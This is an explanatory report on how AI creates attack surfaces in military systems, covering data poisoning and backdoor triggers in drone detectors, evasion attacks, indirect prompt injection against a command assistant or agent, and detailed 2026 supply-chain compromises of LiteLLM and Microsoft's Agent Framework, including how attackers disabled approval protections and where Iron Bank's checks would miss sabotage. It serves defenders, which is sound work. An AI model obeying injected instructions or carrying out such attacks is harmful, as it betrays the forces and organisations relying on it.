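# Attack surfaces created by AI in military systems: shared software, model manipulation and automated reconnaissance

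## What does machine learning add to a military system that an attacker can reach?

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples instead of hand-written rules. To make a program that tells tanks from lorries, engineers collect thousands of labelled pictures and run an algorithm that adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's answers mostly match the labels. Armed forces use machine learning to find vehicles in drone footage, plan supply and predict when an engine will fail. Since late 2025 the US armed forces have also offered their staff general-purpose language models, the technology behind chatbots. All these systems have the usual weaknesses of networked software. Machine learning adds others, because anyone who can influence the examples, the numbers or the incoming pictures can influence the answers.

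Security engineers use the term *attack surface* for all the points at which an attacker can put something into a system, take something out or change how it behaves. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets much of the vocabulary that American agencies use, defines the term similarly and specifically includes points where an attacker can cause an effect without getting in. For example, someone can affect a drone's software by painting the roof of a lorry, without touching a computer.

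US law divides the harm an attacker can do to an information system into loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Confidentiality* means that secrets stay secret, *integrity* that nobody has tampered with the data or the answers, and *availability* that the system works when people need it. The US Department of Defense applies the same categories to military AI. Its guide to securing such systems (DoD, 2025) treats confidentiality and integrity as the usual priorities and adds availability because troops need information in time to use it. *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* (Saltini, 2024) gives a military example of each: a model that leaks the classified data it was trained on, a model that mistakes friendly forces for hostile ones, and a logistics system that goes down and leaves units short of supplies. Saltini also acknowledges that attacks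 on availability, such as ransomware, are not specific to AI.

### One drone and one command system

An invented but ordinary system helps show which points an attacker can reach. A small reconnaissance drone carries a camera and an object detector, a model that draws boxes round the vehicles in each frame and gives each box a label and a confidence score. When the score is high enough, the drone radios a report with the label, position, time and a cropped picture. A command system then puts a symbol on a map. An assistant built on a language model runs alongside the map. It summarises the drone's reports together with messages and supply documents, and answers questions from a staff officer, who decides what to do.

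DoD divides the life of an AI system into design and development, deployment and use, monitoring, and decommissioning. NIST (2025), in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, sorts attackers by what they control: some of the training data (with or without its labels), the model, the source code, the inputs during use, or only the ability to query the model and read its replies. An analyst can therefore ask which of these an enemy could plausibly get at each step in the drone's life.

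The contractor that builds the detector trains it on pictures, some from earlier flights, some from commercial satellites and many from public collections. *Data poisoning* is tampering with training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants, and an attacker can do it without breaking into the defence ministry. As Lohn wrote in *Hacking AI* (2020), a primer for policymakers, attackers might alter the public data that developers start from. An attacker who breaks into the labelling firm can also change labels, for example by marking tanks as lorries. An attacker who can only publish pictures has to use images that other people will label correctly, which is harder but still possible.

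Poisoning can make the detector worse in general, or it can plant a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a signal chosen by the attacker, called the *trigger*. A certain pattern on a tank's roof might make the detector label it "civilian lorry" while it still labels unmarked tanks correctly. NIST notes that backdoors are the only attacks in the research literature that need control of both the training data and the later input. An army can easily control the later input, since it owns the tanks and can paint them. Such a plan would most likely fail at getting the right pictures into the right training set, perhaps years ahead.

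Training turns the pictures into *model weights*, the numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. Developers seldom write the training program from scratch. It relies on *dependencies*, other software it needs to run, and these have their own dependencies, called *transitive dependencies*, which the developers may never have heard of. The developers' tools download all this automatically from a *package registry*, a public store such as PyPI for the programming language Python. An automated *build pipeline* then turns the source code into a finished program and tests, signs and publishes it.

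An attacker who takes over a popular library can reach every project that uses it. This is a *supply-chain attack*, which reaches its victim through a supplier's software, model or data. Attackers have already carried one out through LiteLLM, a library that programs use to call language models. The change can be small. NIST's example of an attacker controlling source code is tampering with the random number generator in a training program. A *bill of materials*, which lists the components of a piece of software or an AI system with their versions and origins, at least lets the buyer check whether a bad library is included.

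Training produces a *model file*, which is used to store and distribute the weights and sometimes includes templates or code that run when someone loads or uses it. An attacker who can write to the contractor's file store, or to the channel that sends updates to the drones, can substitute altered weights or add code. An attacker who can only read the file can still use full knowledge of the model to test disguises on their own computers until one works, which researchers call a white-box attack. Lohn compared this to recovering a crashed spy drone and using it to design camouflage against the others. Armies do lose drones, so unless encryption or a self-wipe protects the file, the enemy can obtain from a lost drone what a company would keep in a guarded data centre.

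Large language models stay on servers, so stealing one requires an intrusion or an insider. A Senate bill from October 2026 would require large AI contractors to report incidents such as stolen weights to the Pentagon within 72 hours, as Vincent reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026).

The programs that run the detector, carry the radio messages and draw the map can contain the same flaws as any other software, including *zero-days*, flaws for which the maker has not yet issued a fix. An attacker could use one of these flaws to delete reports or add false ones to the map without manipulating the model. An *air gap*, the separation of a network from the internet so that data crosses only by controlled transfer, makes this harder, but the drone's reports, the software updates and the new model files still have to cross it.

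An attacker can also reach a model through its camera. An *evasion attack* changes what a deployed model senses so that it gives a wrong answer. The attacker doesn't need to log in or alter the model, only to be in the camera's field of view. NIST cites printed spectacle frames that misled face recognition and black and white markings that misled a road-sign classifier. Related attacks reduce availability by using inputs that make a model run slowly. An attacker trying to fool a drone's detector usually cannot send it test images and see the results, which removes the easiest way to refine a disguise against an unknown model. But Lohn found that causing a specific wrong answer takes more information about the model than causing any error at all, and any error may be enough for someone who wants to hide a tank.

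The assistant is vulnerable to *indirect prompt injection*, in which a language model reads instructions hidden in material and follows them as if its user had given them. The attacker needs to get text into what the assistant reads, such as a captured document, a web page, an e-mail from a supplier or perhaps the transcript of an intercepted radio call. NIST lists this attack under availability, integrity and privacy. The resulting summary could leave out tanks or disclose secrets to the wrong reader. The danger is greater if the assistant is an *AI agent*, a language model that takes actions with software tools over many steps, with little or no human direction, because the hidden text may then cause it to send a message or change a supply order.

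The officer comes last, and sees a symbol and a paragraph. Lohn counts a human in this position as a safeguard who may notice a strange input or overrule an odd decision. Esti Peshin, a former head of the cyber division at Israel Aerospace Industries, was less confident, arguing in The Jerusalem Post that trust in automation can turn into dependence on it when events move fast. An enemy could also create the opposite problem, using cheap decoys to set off false alarms until nobody believes the symbols.

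DoD expects AI systems to change while in operation, for example through periodic or continuous updates to the training data. If the contractor retrains the drone's detector on recent footage, a deception that nobody caught can become a training example. When the army retires the drone, the old model file remains useful to anyone who wants to study its successor, unless someone erases it.

### Why a learned model differs from ordinary code

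A programmer who wants the drone to ignore objects shorter than two metres writes a line of code that a reviewer can read. The detector instead uses many learned weights, no single one of which stands for "tank". Lohn explains that training fits whatever patterns the data contain and cannot separate the useful ones from the accidental. If most tanks in the training pictures stood on mud, mud may raise the detector's score for "tank", and attackers look for accidental patterns like this.

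Testers cannot try every input to an image model. A colour picture of 640 by 640 pixels holds 1,228,800 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are 256 to the power 1,228,800 different pictures, a figure with almost three million digits. Ordinary software also accepts more inputs than anyone could try, although Peshin drew a contrast on this point with older defence systems, whose certification assumes behaviour that engineers can test exhaustively. But with ordinary code, a tester can read that every height under two metres takes the same path, try a few values around the boundary and be fairly confident about the rest. A neural network offers no such grouping of inputs, so a tester can conclude less from a sample.

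In a demonstration by Lohn, a standard image classifier labelled a photograph of a Georgetown University building as a castle, with 85.8% confidence. After changes too slight for a person to notice, it labelled the image as a triceratops, with 99.9% confidence. The attack took fewer than 20 lines of code and about a second to run. Lohn had an exact copy of the model and could adjust every pixel. An enemy on the ground usually can't adjust every pixel and may not have a copy of the model. But a tester who checked only the original photograph would not have discovered that the altered version was misclassified.

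Cryptographers can prove some of their methods secure under stated conditions, but NIST points out that no comparable proofs exist for the widely used machine-learning algorithms. Engineers can formally verify limited properties of a neural network, though this takes a lot of computing. The main support for most defences is that they seem to work, and researchers have repeatedly published defences that stronger attacks then broke.

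Flaws in a model are also slower to repair than flaws in code. A programmer can often correct the faulty lines of code and send out a patch. Fixing a flaw in the detector may require collecting examples of the failure, labelling them, retraining the model, checking that the new version has not become worse at something else, and delivering a new file to every drone. One standard remedy, adversarial training, adds attack examples with their correct labels to the training set, but tends to reduce accuracy on normal pictures. In 2020, Lohn likened model flaws to hardware flaws and judged that retraining costs more than finding a new attack. The computing needed to retrain a small detector is probably a minor expense now, but labelling and retesting are still significant expenses.

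Engineers can often protect the system without fixing the model. A self-driving car that misreads a stop sign may still stop if its laser detects crossing traffic. Similarly, engineers could prevent the command system from marking a target based on one camera alone. Such protections also matter for approval, because before a system runs on a US government network, an official has to grant an *authorisation to operate*, the formal decision to accept its security risk. A *red team*, a group with permission to attack a system to find its weaknesses, can inform that decision. If the model then changes in use, the system is no longer quite the one the official approved.

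### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

Everything so far concerns attacks *on* AI, where the target is a model, its data or the software around it. In an attack *with* AI, the attacker uses a model as a tool, and the target may be a system with no machine learning, such as a payroll server. The two need different defences. Retraining can make a detector harder to fool with paint, but protecting the payroll server requires measures such as patching its software.

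In practice, attacks that use AI and attacks on AI can each lead to the other. Much of the work of an intrusion is *reconnaissance*, in which the attacker learns what systems, people and weaknesses a target has, and AI agents have already carried out most steps of some real intrusions. An enemy who wants to poison the drone's training data could use agents to find out which firm labels the pictures and which of its servers lacks a patch. Conversely, an attacker who uses hidden text to take control of the command system's assistant gains an AI tool inside the network, with the defender's permissions.

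### How much of this is in use

The language-model half of the example is no longer speculative. GenAI.mil, the portal through which US defence personnel use commercial models, opened in December 2025. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reported that by September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people had used it, about half a million of them almost daily. About 80,000 were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began. A day after Harper's report, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a higher official figure. The two figures are inconsistent, but both exceed half the workforce. An attacker who steals any of these accounts can send queries to the models, which the enemy under the drone has little opportunity to do.

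Counts of agents are harder to trust. In May the War Department announced that staff had deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents" on GenAI.mil, while Harper cites an official figure of 100,000 from earlier in the year. Yet Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that one official complained in September that they could not build agents there or connect the portal to an inbox. Many of these agents are probably simple tools that take few actions on their own.

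The same May announcement also covered classified networks, with agreements for SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy their AI at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Level 6 networks handle secret data and that some of the companies were still settling the details. Frontier models were already on such networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that the department had relied on a single model, from the company Anthropic, and had moved about 90% of that classified work to other suppliers after a dispute over limits on military use. The work on Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that more than 100,000 personnel use, had moved months before. With more suppliers, a flaw in one model no longer affects everything, but an attacker has more companies to target.

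The Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the closest real system to the invented command system. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* reports that in August 2026 NGC2 combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors around Lattice, a platform from the defence company Anduril. The applications handle radio communications, electronic warfare, planning, drone operations and tracking units on a map. An internal Army memo had called an early prototype very high risk, but officials now say security is part of the design from the start. In the exercise Axios attended, some soldiers lost access to parts of the platform because of connectivity problems that no enemy had caused, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use their tablets.

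The Army is expanding NGC2 before these issues are settled. In June it aimed to link two divisions through the system by the end of the year (Williams, 2026, *Army aims to sync two divisions using next-gen C2 by year's end*). It has asked for $4 billion for NGC2 in fiscal 2027, and in October it awarded nine companies $93.6 million to build more applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). Each new application brings its own dependencies, most of them written by people who don't know about NGC2.

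## How does a tampered software library get into an AI system?

Usually a developer or an automated build installs the tampered library with one ordinary command. Suppose a contractor building the assistant for the invented command system wants a toolkit for AI agents. A developer types an install command with the toolkit's name. The installer, a program such as pip, looks up the name on PyPI and picks the newest version that fits any limits the developer has set. Then it reads that version's list of dependencies, the other packages the toolkit requires. These might include LiteLLM, the library for calling language models, in any version from 1.80 up. The installer picks a version of LiteLLM, reads its dependencies, and repeats the process until it has found every required package. It then downloads the files and unpacks them into a folder where Python looks for libraries.

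The developer's request for one package may have installed a hundred. A toolkit that accepts LiteLLM version "1.80 or later" also accepts any newer version the publisher uploads. If a build pipeline runs the install command forty times a day, any of those runs can bring in new code that nobody at the contractor has looked at.

Developers accept this because shared code saves so much work. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021), a paper on the shared resources of machine learning, gives the example of Google Translate, whose engineers cut its code from 500,000 lines to 500 by switching to neural networks. Those 500 lines rely on TensorFlow, a machine-learning library with 2.5 million lines. Lohn thought the builder of such a system would find it virtually impossible to identify everyone who had shaped its components. Reliance on shared code has grown since. In March 2021, developers downloaded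 TensorFlow from PyPI about 4 million times a month. They now install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026).

### When the code in a package runs

Some packages arrive as source code with a build script, which the installer runs on the developer's machine. Others arrive ready-built, and their code normally runs only when a program imports the library. In May 2026 attackers put malware that ran on import into a release of the Python package from Mistral AI, a French company. LiteLLM (2026) told its users they were safe, because LiteLLM calls Mistral's models over the web and never imports that package.

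An attacker can use a start-up file to run code even if no program imports the tampered library. Every time Python starts, it checks its library folder for files ending in ".pth". Packages use these files to add folders to the search path, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with "import". A package containing such a file can therefore run code whenever someone starts a Python program in that environment, whether a training job, a test or the installer itself. Attackers used start-up files in all three of the 2026 compromises described below.

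The code has the same permissions as the person or service that started Python. On a build server, it can often read passwords and access keys, which developers keep in *environment variables* (settings that the operating system passes to each program). An attacker can steal these without knowing anything about machine learning. On a training server, the code may also have access to the training data and model weights, so an attacker could use the library to tamper with a model before anyone deploys it.

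### How one theft leads to the next

Most malware on PyPI comes in new packages. In typosquatting, attackers give these packages names that look like those of popular libraries and wait for somebody to mistype. Lohn counted at least 40 cases on PyPI from 2017 to 2020. In 2016 an undergraduate used lookalike names to infect 23 US government accounts and two US military ones. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, too many for its staff to inspect by hand.

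An attacker does better to poison a package that people already trust, but this requires the right to publish it. Maintainers, the people in charge of a package, often prove their identity to PyPI with an *API token*, a long password meant for programs. Anyone who steals the token can publish in the maintainer's name. Some machines that install the poisoned release will belong to maintainers of other packages and hold their tokens, so the attacker can poison those packages too. PyPI expects this cycle to continue as long as it yields credentials. The number of poisoned packages grows if each poisoned release yields more than one usable publishing token on average. Removing bad releases quickly and cancelling stolen tokens both lower that average.

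Two older attacks on AI libraries used other routes. In December 2022 an attacker reached users of PyTorch, one of the main libraries for training neural networks, without stealing any credentials. PyTorch's daily test builds depended on a package named torchtriton from the PyTorch team's own store. The attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, and pip installed that package instead. For about five days, Linux users who installed the test builds also received a program that could collect files such as their login keys. The stable version of PyTorch was unaffected.

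In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a vision library used to build object detectors like the one on the hypothetical drone. They submitted a proposed code change with commands hidden in its name. An automated workflow ran those commands as part of its own script, and the official pipeline then published two versions containing a cryptocurrency miner. Days later, the attackers used a publishing token to upload two more directly.

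### LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM's build pipeline ran Trivy, an open-source scanner that checks software for known security flaws. LiteLLM had not set the pipeline to use a specific version of Trivy, so when attackers compromised Trivy, the pipeline downloaded and ran their version.

*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's two leading executives, names two further causes. All the steps of the pipeline shared one environment, and that environment held LiteLLM's publishing credentials as permanent secrets. The scanner only needed to read code, but it could also read the PyPI token, which the attackers obtained.

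On 24 March at 10:39 UTC the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, followed soon afterwards by 1.82.8. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes these as direct uploads that bypassed the pipeline, and the source code on GitHub stayed clean. In 1.82.7 the malware was in the gateway, a server program that organisations run to route requests to language models, so it mainly threatened those who ran the gateway. Version 1.82.8 added a start-up file, which put everyone who installed that version at risk. The malware searched for login keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

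PyPI received the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and twelve more followed. It quarantined the releases after 2 hours 32 minutes, by which time users had downloaded them more than 119,000 times. PyPI says LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute across all versions, which would be about 258,000 in 152 minutes. Downloads of the bad releases equal about 46% of that total. PyPI estimates the share at 40 to 50% and concludes that these installs had no fixed version, so they took the newest one.

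LiteLLM reports a much shorter exposure of about 40 minutes. At the normal rate, users would install all versions combined only 68,000 times in that period, far fewer than the downloads PyPI counted for the bad versions alone. PyPI's figure is probably right because it runs the registry and has the logs, though traffic may have been unusually heavy that morning.

The number of downloads doesn't show how many organisations were affected, since one busy build server can account for hundreds of downloads. In August, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of build pipelines. The pipeline figure exceeds PyPI's download count, so it must measure something else, perhaps pipelines whose credentials were stored on an affected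 machine.

Some of those affected had never chosen to install LiteLLM. It was a transitive dependency, installed automatically because other software they used, such as an agent toolkit, relied on it. Users of LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made bundle of the program and everything it needs, were not affected because its makers had fixed the version of each component.

The same campaign hit telnyx, a package for a telephone and messaging service. PyPI's automatic quarantine system, which gives extra weight to reports from trusted researchers, caught that package, but only after 3 hours 42 minutes. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the March campaign was later tied to a group called TeamPCP, and that Australian police have charged two men as alleged members.

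### LiteLLM again, in October

After the March attack, LiteLLM replaced its credentials, brought in Google's security firm Mandiant, checked its last 20 releases and deleted about 6,000 old branches of its code. It set up a new pipeline that kept testing, scanning and publishing separate. It also hired a firm to audit the gateway and began paying outsiders who reported flaws.

On 27 May an employee accidentally put a configuration file in a public repository. It contained the master key to an internal tool that ran AI agents. Colleagues noticed quickly, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key. An attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days later (Jensen and Wang, 2026, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*).

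The internal tool was experimental, and its agents proposed changes to LiteLLM's code on GitHub. Someone had given them access through a token that belonged to the organisation's owner and had no limit on what it could do. With this token, the attacker could change any of LiteLLM's repositories and ran jobs on internal code. These jobs leaked more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers.

The attacker next tried to make the release system fetch its code from a malicious repository. The change needed approval, which the attacker could not get, so they used the owner's token to turn off the protections. A release also normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to allow more frequent releases, so any two engineers could start and approve one. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one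 to start the release and the other to approve it. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to relax the rule anyway, but more noticeably.

At 11:40 UTC on 21 October, LiteLLM's pipeline, in LiteLLM's words, "built, signed and published" version 1.107.0 with malware inside. The release went to PyPI and the container registries, so this time it could also affect users of the container images. LiteLLM's staff noticed shortly before 13:00. PyPI stopped serving the release at 13:23, but the images stayed up until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people with registry access.

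Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that the malware stole credentials, including the keys to language models stored in LiteLLM's gateway, and started a background program. Once an hour, this program looked up a server address, repeated the theft, and downloaded and ran whatever code the server supplied, so a victim who only replaced their passwords would soon have lost the new ones too. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, Microsoft's analysis (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026), likewise describes start-up hooks and the loading of remote code.

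According to the cloud-security company Wiz, whose figures Martin cites, users downloaded the release about 49,000 times. At the rate PyPI gave for March, LiteLLM would have had about 175,000 installs in the 103 minutes the release was on PyPI. On that basis, roughly 28% of users took the newest version, down from 46%. Perhaps more users had learned to specify which version to install. But the drop is weak evidence of this, because LiteLLM's traffic may have changed since March and the two download counts come from different organisations.

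Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals do this to run models at the victim's expense, but an intelligence service with the same access might have had a different aim. By late October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

### Microsoft's Agent Framework in November

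Four weeks later an attacker poisoned Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents. The first bad version appeared on PyPI at 20:35 UTC on 17 November and the second at 21:08, and both were gone by about 21:30, according to *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), an analysis published by Wiz. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the bad versions stole credentials for Microsoft's cloud and for two build services whenever Python started.

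Few people can have installed the tampered versions. The package gets about 41,000 downloads a week, so 55 minutes would bring about 220 across all versions. The attacker sent the stolen data to a free web service that records at most 100 messages, and Wiz confirmed that it captured no more than 50. The malware sent a message each time Python started, so the messages may have come from fewer machines than that.

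Nobody outside Microsoft knows how the attacker got in, and Microsoft had not explained it as of 22 November, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026). The public source code had no release matching the first bad version, and a companion package that Microsoft normally publishes alongside it was missing. Read infers that someone may have built the package elsewhere and uploaded it directly. Earlier in 2026, attackers used a stolen PyPI token to compromise another Microsoft package, durabletask, though Wiz has not linked the two incidents. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) reported in December that Microsoft advised rebuilding affected environments as well as renewing the credentials.

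### Which defences would have worked

The table shows whether each defence would have protected a user who already had it in place. The defences in the last two columns also require the publisher to act.

| Attack | Locked versions with hashes | Three-day wait | Short-lived publishing credentials | Signature check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| torchtriton, 2022 | Yes | Only for the first three days | No | Only if pip had required PyTorch's signature |
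| Ultralytics, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Second pair of releases only | Second pair of releases only |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Yes | Yes | Probably, with the scanner kept separate | Yes, if LiteLLM had signed its packages |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Agent Framework, November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably |

**Locking.** A lock file records the exact version of every package in the tree, along with a *hash* of each file, which is a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents that changes if even one byte does. The installer refuses any file whose hash doesn't match. A user locked to LiteLLM 1.82.6 would have kept installing that version throughout the March attack. The hash adds protection when a different file is served under the expected name, as with torchtriton. PyPI warns that pip's "freeze" command, which many developers use to lock packages, records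 versions but no hashes.

Locking would also have helped one step earlier in March. If LiteLLM had locked a good version of Trivy, the attackers would not have got the token through Trivy. But somebody has to update a lock file, and a developer who did so at noon UTC on 24 March would have recorded the malicious version and its correct hash. Every later build would then have tried to install that version.

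A waiting period, which PyPI calls a dependency cooldown, addresses this weakness. The installer ignores any release younger than a set age, which is three days in PyPI's example. All the bad releases of 2026 described here were gone from PyPI within four hours, so a one-day wait would have been enough. Torchtriton stayed up for about five days, so a three-day wait would have been too short.

If everybody waits to install a new release, no users will be running it to discover malware. In March the 13 reports came from concerned users. PyPI also relies on researchers who scan new releases and can spot a credential stealer before it has a victim, but only if the malware is recognisable. Lohn describes how attackers added a secret password to Juniper network equipment, disguised as debugging code, which went unnoticed for two years. In another of Lohn's cases, malicious code in a popular library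 stole logins only once it was inside one particular Bitcoin wallet.

Waiting before installing a new release has worked well so far, but against attackers who had to act quickly. Thieves who want to sell credentials must act before somebody removes the package, which makes them easier to detect. A state that wanted to get into one army's detector could write code that did nothing for a month, or until it found a certain file.

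Waiting to install new releases also delays security fixes, which leaves known flaws open for longer. In April 2026 LiteLLM fixed a flaw in how its gateway checked access keys, which could expose the database behind the gateway. According to *Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026), the company released the fix before it published a warning. Sysdig, a security firm, saw attackers trying to exploit the flaw about 36 hours after the warning had spread, according to a timeline by Penligent, another security company. A user who always waited 72 hours before installing any new release would still have been running the flawed version by then, unless the fix had come out at least 36 hours before the warning.

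Two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, therefore skip the wait for security updates by default. This seems the right rule, but the choice of version still matters. The April flaw was fixed in "v1.83.7 and later", and a future release in that range could be poisoned. A version with the fix that has been out for a while is safer than the newest one.

On 15 October, Woollacott (2026), in *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, passed on advice to patch LiteLLM immediately. Six days later, the malicious version 1.107.0 came out. A team that responded to the advice by installing the newest LiteLLM every morning would have been safe from the flaws but may well have installed the malware.

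For the most severe flaws, LiteLLM now plans to give organisations the fix through a private registry before it publishes the patch and the warning. This would give them time to upgrade before attackers can study the patch, but it would not help people who have LiteLLM only because another package depends on it and don't know it is there.

PyPI's Trusted Publishing replaces a project's permanent token with short-lived ones, which PyPI issues after the build service confirms which workflow is running. This would probably have prevented the March attack, since there would have been no permanent PyPI token for the scanner to steal. The scanner also has to run in a separate environment, or malware inside it could request a fresh token. The second Agent Framework release did something similar on build servers with the right permission, requesting short-lived tokens that an attacker could exchange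 for access to Microsoft's cloud.

LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing after March, but it made no difference in October because the attacker was by then issuing commands to the legitimate pipeline. The first two tampered Ultralytics releases also came from the project's legitimate pipeline. The October failures were more basic. Nobody had cancelled an exposed key, and a token had far more power than its job required. Fixing either problem would have broken the chain of attack that Jensen and Wang describe.

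A digital signature proves that a file came from whoever controls the signing key or the signing workflow, and that nobody has altered it since. Users who check signatures can detect files uploaded by another route. Signatures did not help with LiteLLM 1.107.0, because the real pipeline had signed it. In November LiteLLM switched to signing without a stored key, which leaves no key to steal, but a hijacked pipeline could still produce a valid signature.

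Comparing a release with its public source code would have caught more. Singh found that no public version of LiteLLM's code contained the folder with the malware, and that the source tagged as 1.107.0 listed its version as 1.108.0. The first bad Agent Framework release had no matching source. But clean releases don't match their source perfectly either. Four of the five altered files that Singh found in 1.107.0 contained a harmless edit that also appears in clean releases. A tool that blocked every mismatch would have blocked clean releases too, and its users would probably have switched it off.

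An organisation can use a software bill of materials to find a tampered package such as LiteLLM 1.82.8 after it has been installed, but not to prevent the installation. A complete bill includes transitive dependencies, so the organisation can find LiteLLM even if nobody there chose it. In March, LiteLLM published user-written scripts that searched an organisation's build logs for the two tampered versions.

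Searching the logs was also necessary because a bill of materials normally describes only the finished product. If a test job installed the bad release, ran for three minutes and deleted everything, the release would not appear on the product's list, even though the job's credentials had been stolen. Trivy would not have appeared either, since it checked LiteLLM's code without being part of it. A defence buyer who asks a contractor for a bill of materials should therefore ask for one that also covers the build pipeline.

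## How much do armed forces depend on shared software, and does isolation protect them?

Armed forces depend on shared software largely because their suppliers do. A contractor building a drone's detector installs open-source packages, and a software firm sells the army a commercial product that contains many more. Military programmers also download ready-made components from repositories that the armed forces run. There is no public count of the open-source packages in US military systems, so the evidence comes from individual cases.

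The US Army deliberately buys commercial software. In the early NGC2 prototype, Anduril combined its own software with other firms' products, such as Govini's logistics tool, and planned to keep replacing those products as better ones appeared, according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time*. Zach Kramer, the head of Anduril's mission command office, described a cycle of three weeks of development followed by a field test. *Army Modernization* (2026), an audit by GAO, Congress's watchdog, adds that the Army's call for commercial proposals stays open for two years. The Army can therefore drop a poor product quickly, but the software NGC2 depends on can change every few weeks, so a list of its dependencies soon goes out of date.

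### What Iron Bank checks

The Pentagon has a store called Iron Bank that supplies containers, which are ready-made software bundles like the ones LiteLLM publishes. Platform One, the Pentagon software organisation that runs the store, includes JupyterLab and Miniconda in its *Explore projects* list. Machine-learning engineers commonly use both tools.

*Understanding the Pipeline* explains how a container is added to the Iron Bank collection. Normally the supplier writes the build instructions and Iron Bank builds the container. Iron Bank's pipeline downloads the outside files on the supplier's list and checks their hashes. The build then runs without access to the open internet, except through intermediary servers that fetch packages from PyPI, npm (the main JavaScript registry) and registries for two other languages. The pipeline produces a bill of materials, and scanners search the container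 for known flaws, known malware and unsafe settings. Iron Bank then signs and publishes the container.

The checklist in Iron Bank's *Getting Started* includes a human review by the team that runs the process and another of the supplier's explanations for any remaining flaws. Iron Bank's *Acceptance Baseline Criteria* sets limits of one critical finding and four high-severity findings. A supplier has 15 days to deal with a critical flaw, 35 for a high-severity one and 180 for a medium one. Iron Bank also rechecks published containers every 12 hours.

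All this removes many old flaws but is much less effective at catching sabotage. Flaw scanners compare the container's contents with catalogues of reported flaws, and the antivirus scanner uses a database of known malware, which its makers update daily, so a new backdoor would not appear in either. Iron Bank has also set the scan of the program's dependencies to report problems without blocking a release.

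Suppose a supplier had submitted a container with LiteLLM on 24 March 2026 without locking the version. Iron Bank accepts projects that have no lock file, and its pipeline includes a step to work out their dependencies. The intermediary server could have fetched the poisoned version 1.82.8 from PyPI unless it holds back new releases, and Iron Bank's guide mentions no such delay. The isolated build would have stopped the malware from sending anything out, and the attempt might have made the build fail and alerted someone. But malware that did not try to send anything during the build could have ended up in a signed container, with its start-up file ready to run wherever a customer used the container.

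Some of Iron Bank's rules also make a waiting period harder to apply. Its *Overview* requires suppliers to use the latest release in a series for their dependencies, and to submit updates to their own applications no later than the day of public release. This closes known flaws quickly but leaves suppliers little time to see whether a new release is malicious.

Approved suppliers can skip the Iron Bank build. Iron Bank then takes a finished container from the supplier's registry and scans it. This process would offer little protection against an attack like the one on LiteLLM in October, when the supplier's real pipeline built and signed the malware.

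An Iron Bank listing is not an authorisation to operate, and the programme that uses a container must still judge the risk. Outside a core set of tools called Big Bang, Iron Bank can make a container available before anyone has reviewed all the findings. This seems to conflict with the review in the checklist, so a buyer should find out which checks a particular container went through.

The store and its scan reports are public. Outside researchers can use them to look for weaknesses the Pentagon has missed, and a foreign intelligence service can use them to learn which packages are worth attacking. But a listing doesn't show which units, if any, use a container.

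### One maintainer in Russia

In August 2025 the security firm Hunted Labs reported that at least 30 ready-made software packages in the Defense Department contained fast-glob, a tool programmers use to search for files. Its only maintainer was Denis Malinochkin, who lives in Russia and works for Yandex, a large Russian technology company. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Russia-based Yandex employee oversees open-source software approved for DOD use*, Iron Bank listed fast-glob, more than 5,000 projects used it, and developers downloaded it about 70 million times a week.

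Fast-glob is not an AI library, and nobody had found malicious code in it. Hunted Labs co-founder Hayden Smith said Malinochkin appeared innocuous. Slashdot, quoting The Register, reported that the firm had found no ties between Malinochkin and any threat actor.

Malinochkin told Nextgov/FCW that the work on fast-glob began before the job at Yandex and had never been part of it. Malinochkin also said that anyone could audit the code and that nobody had ever asked for hidden changes or for data from users' systems.

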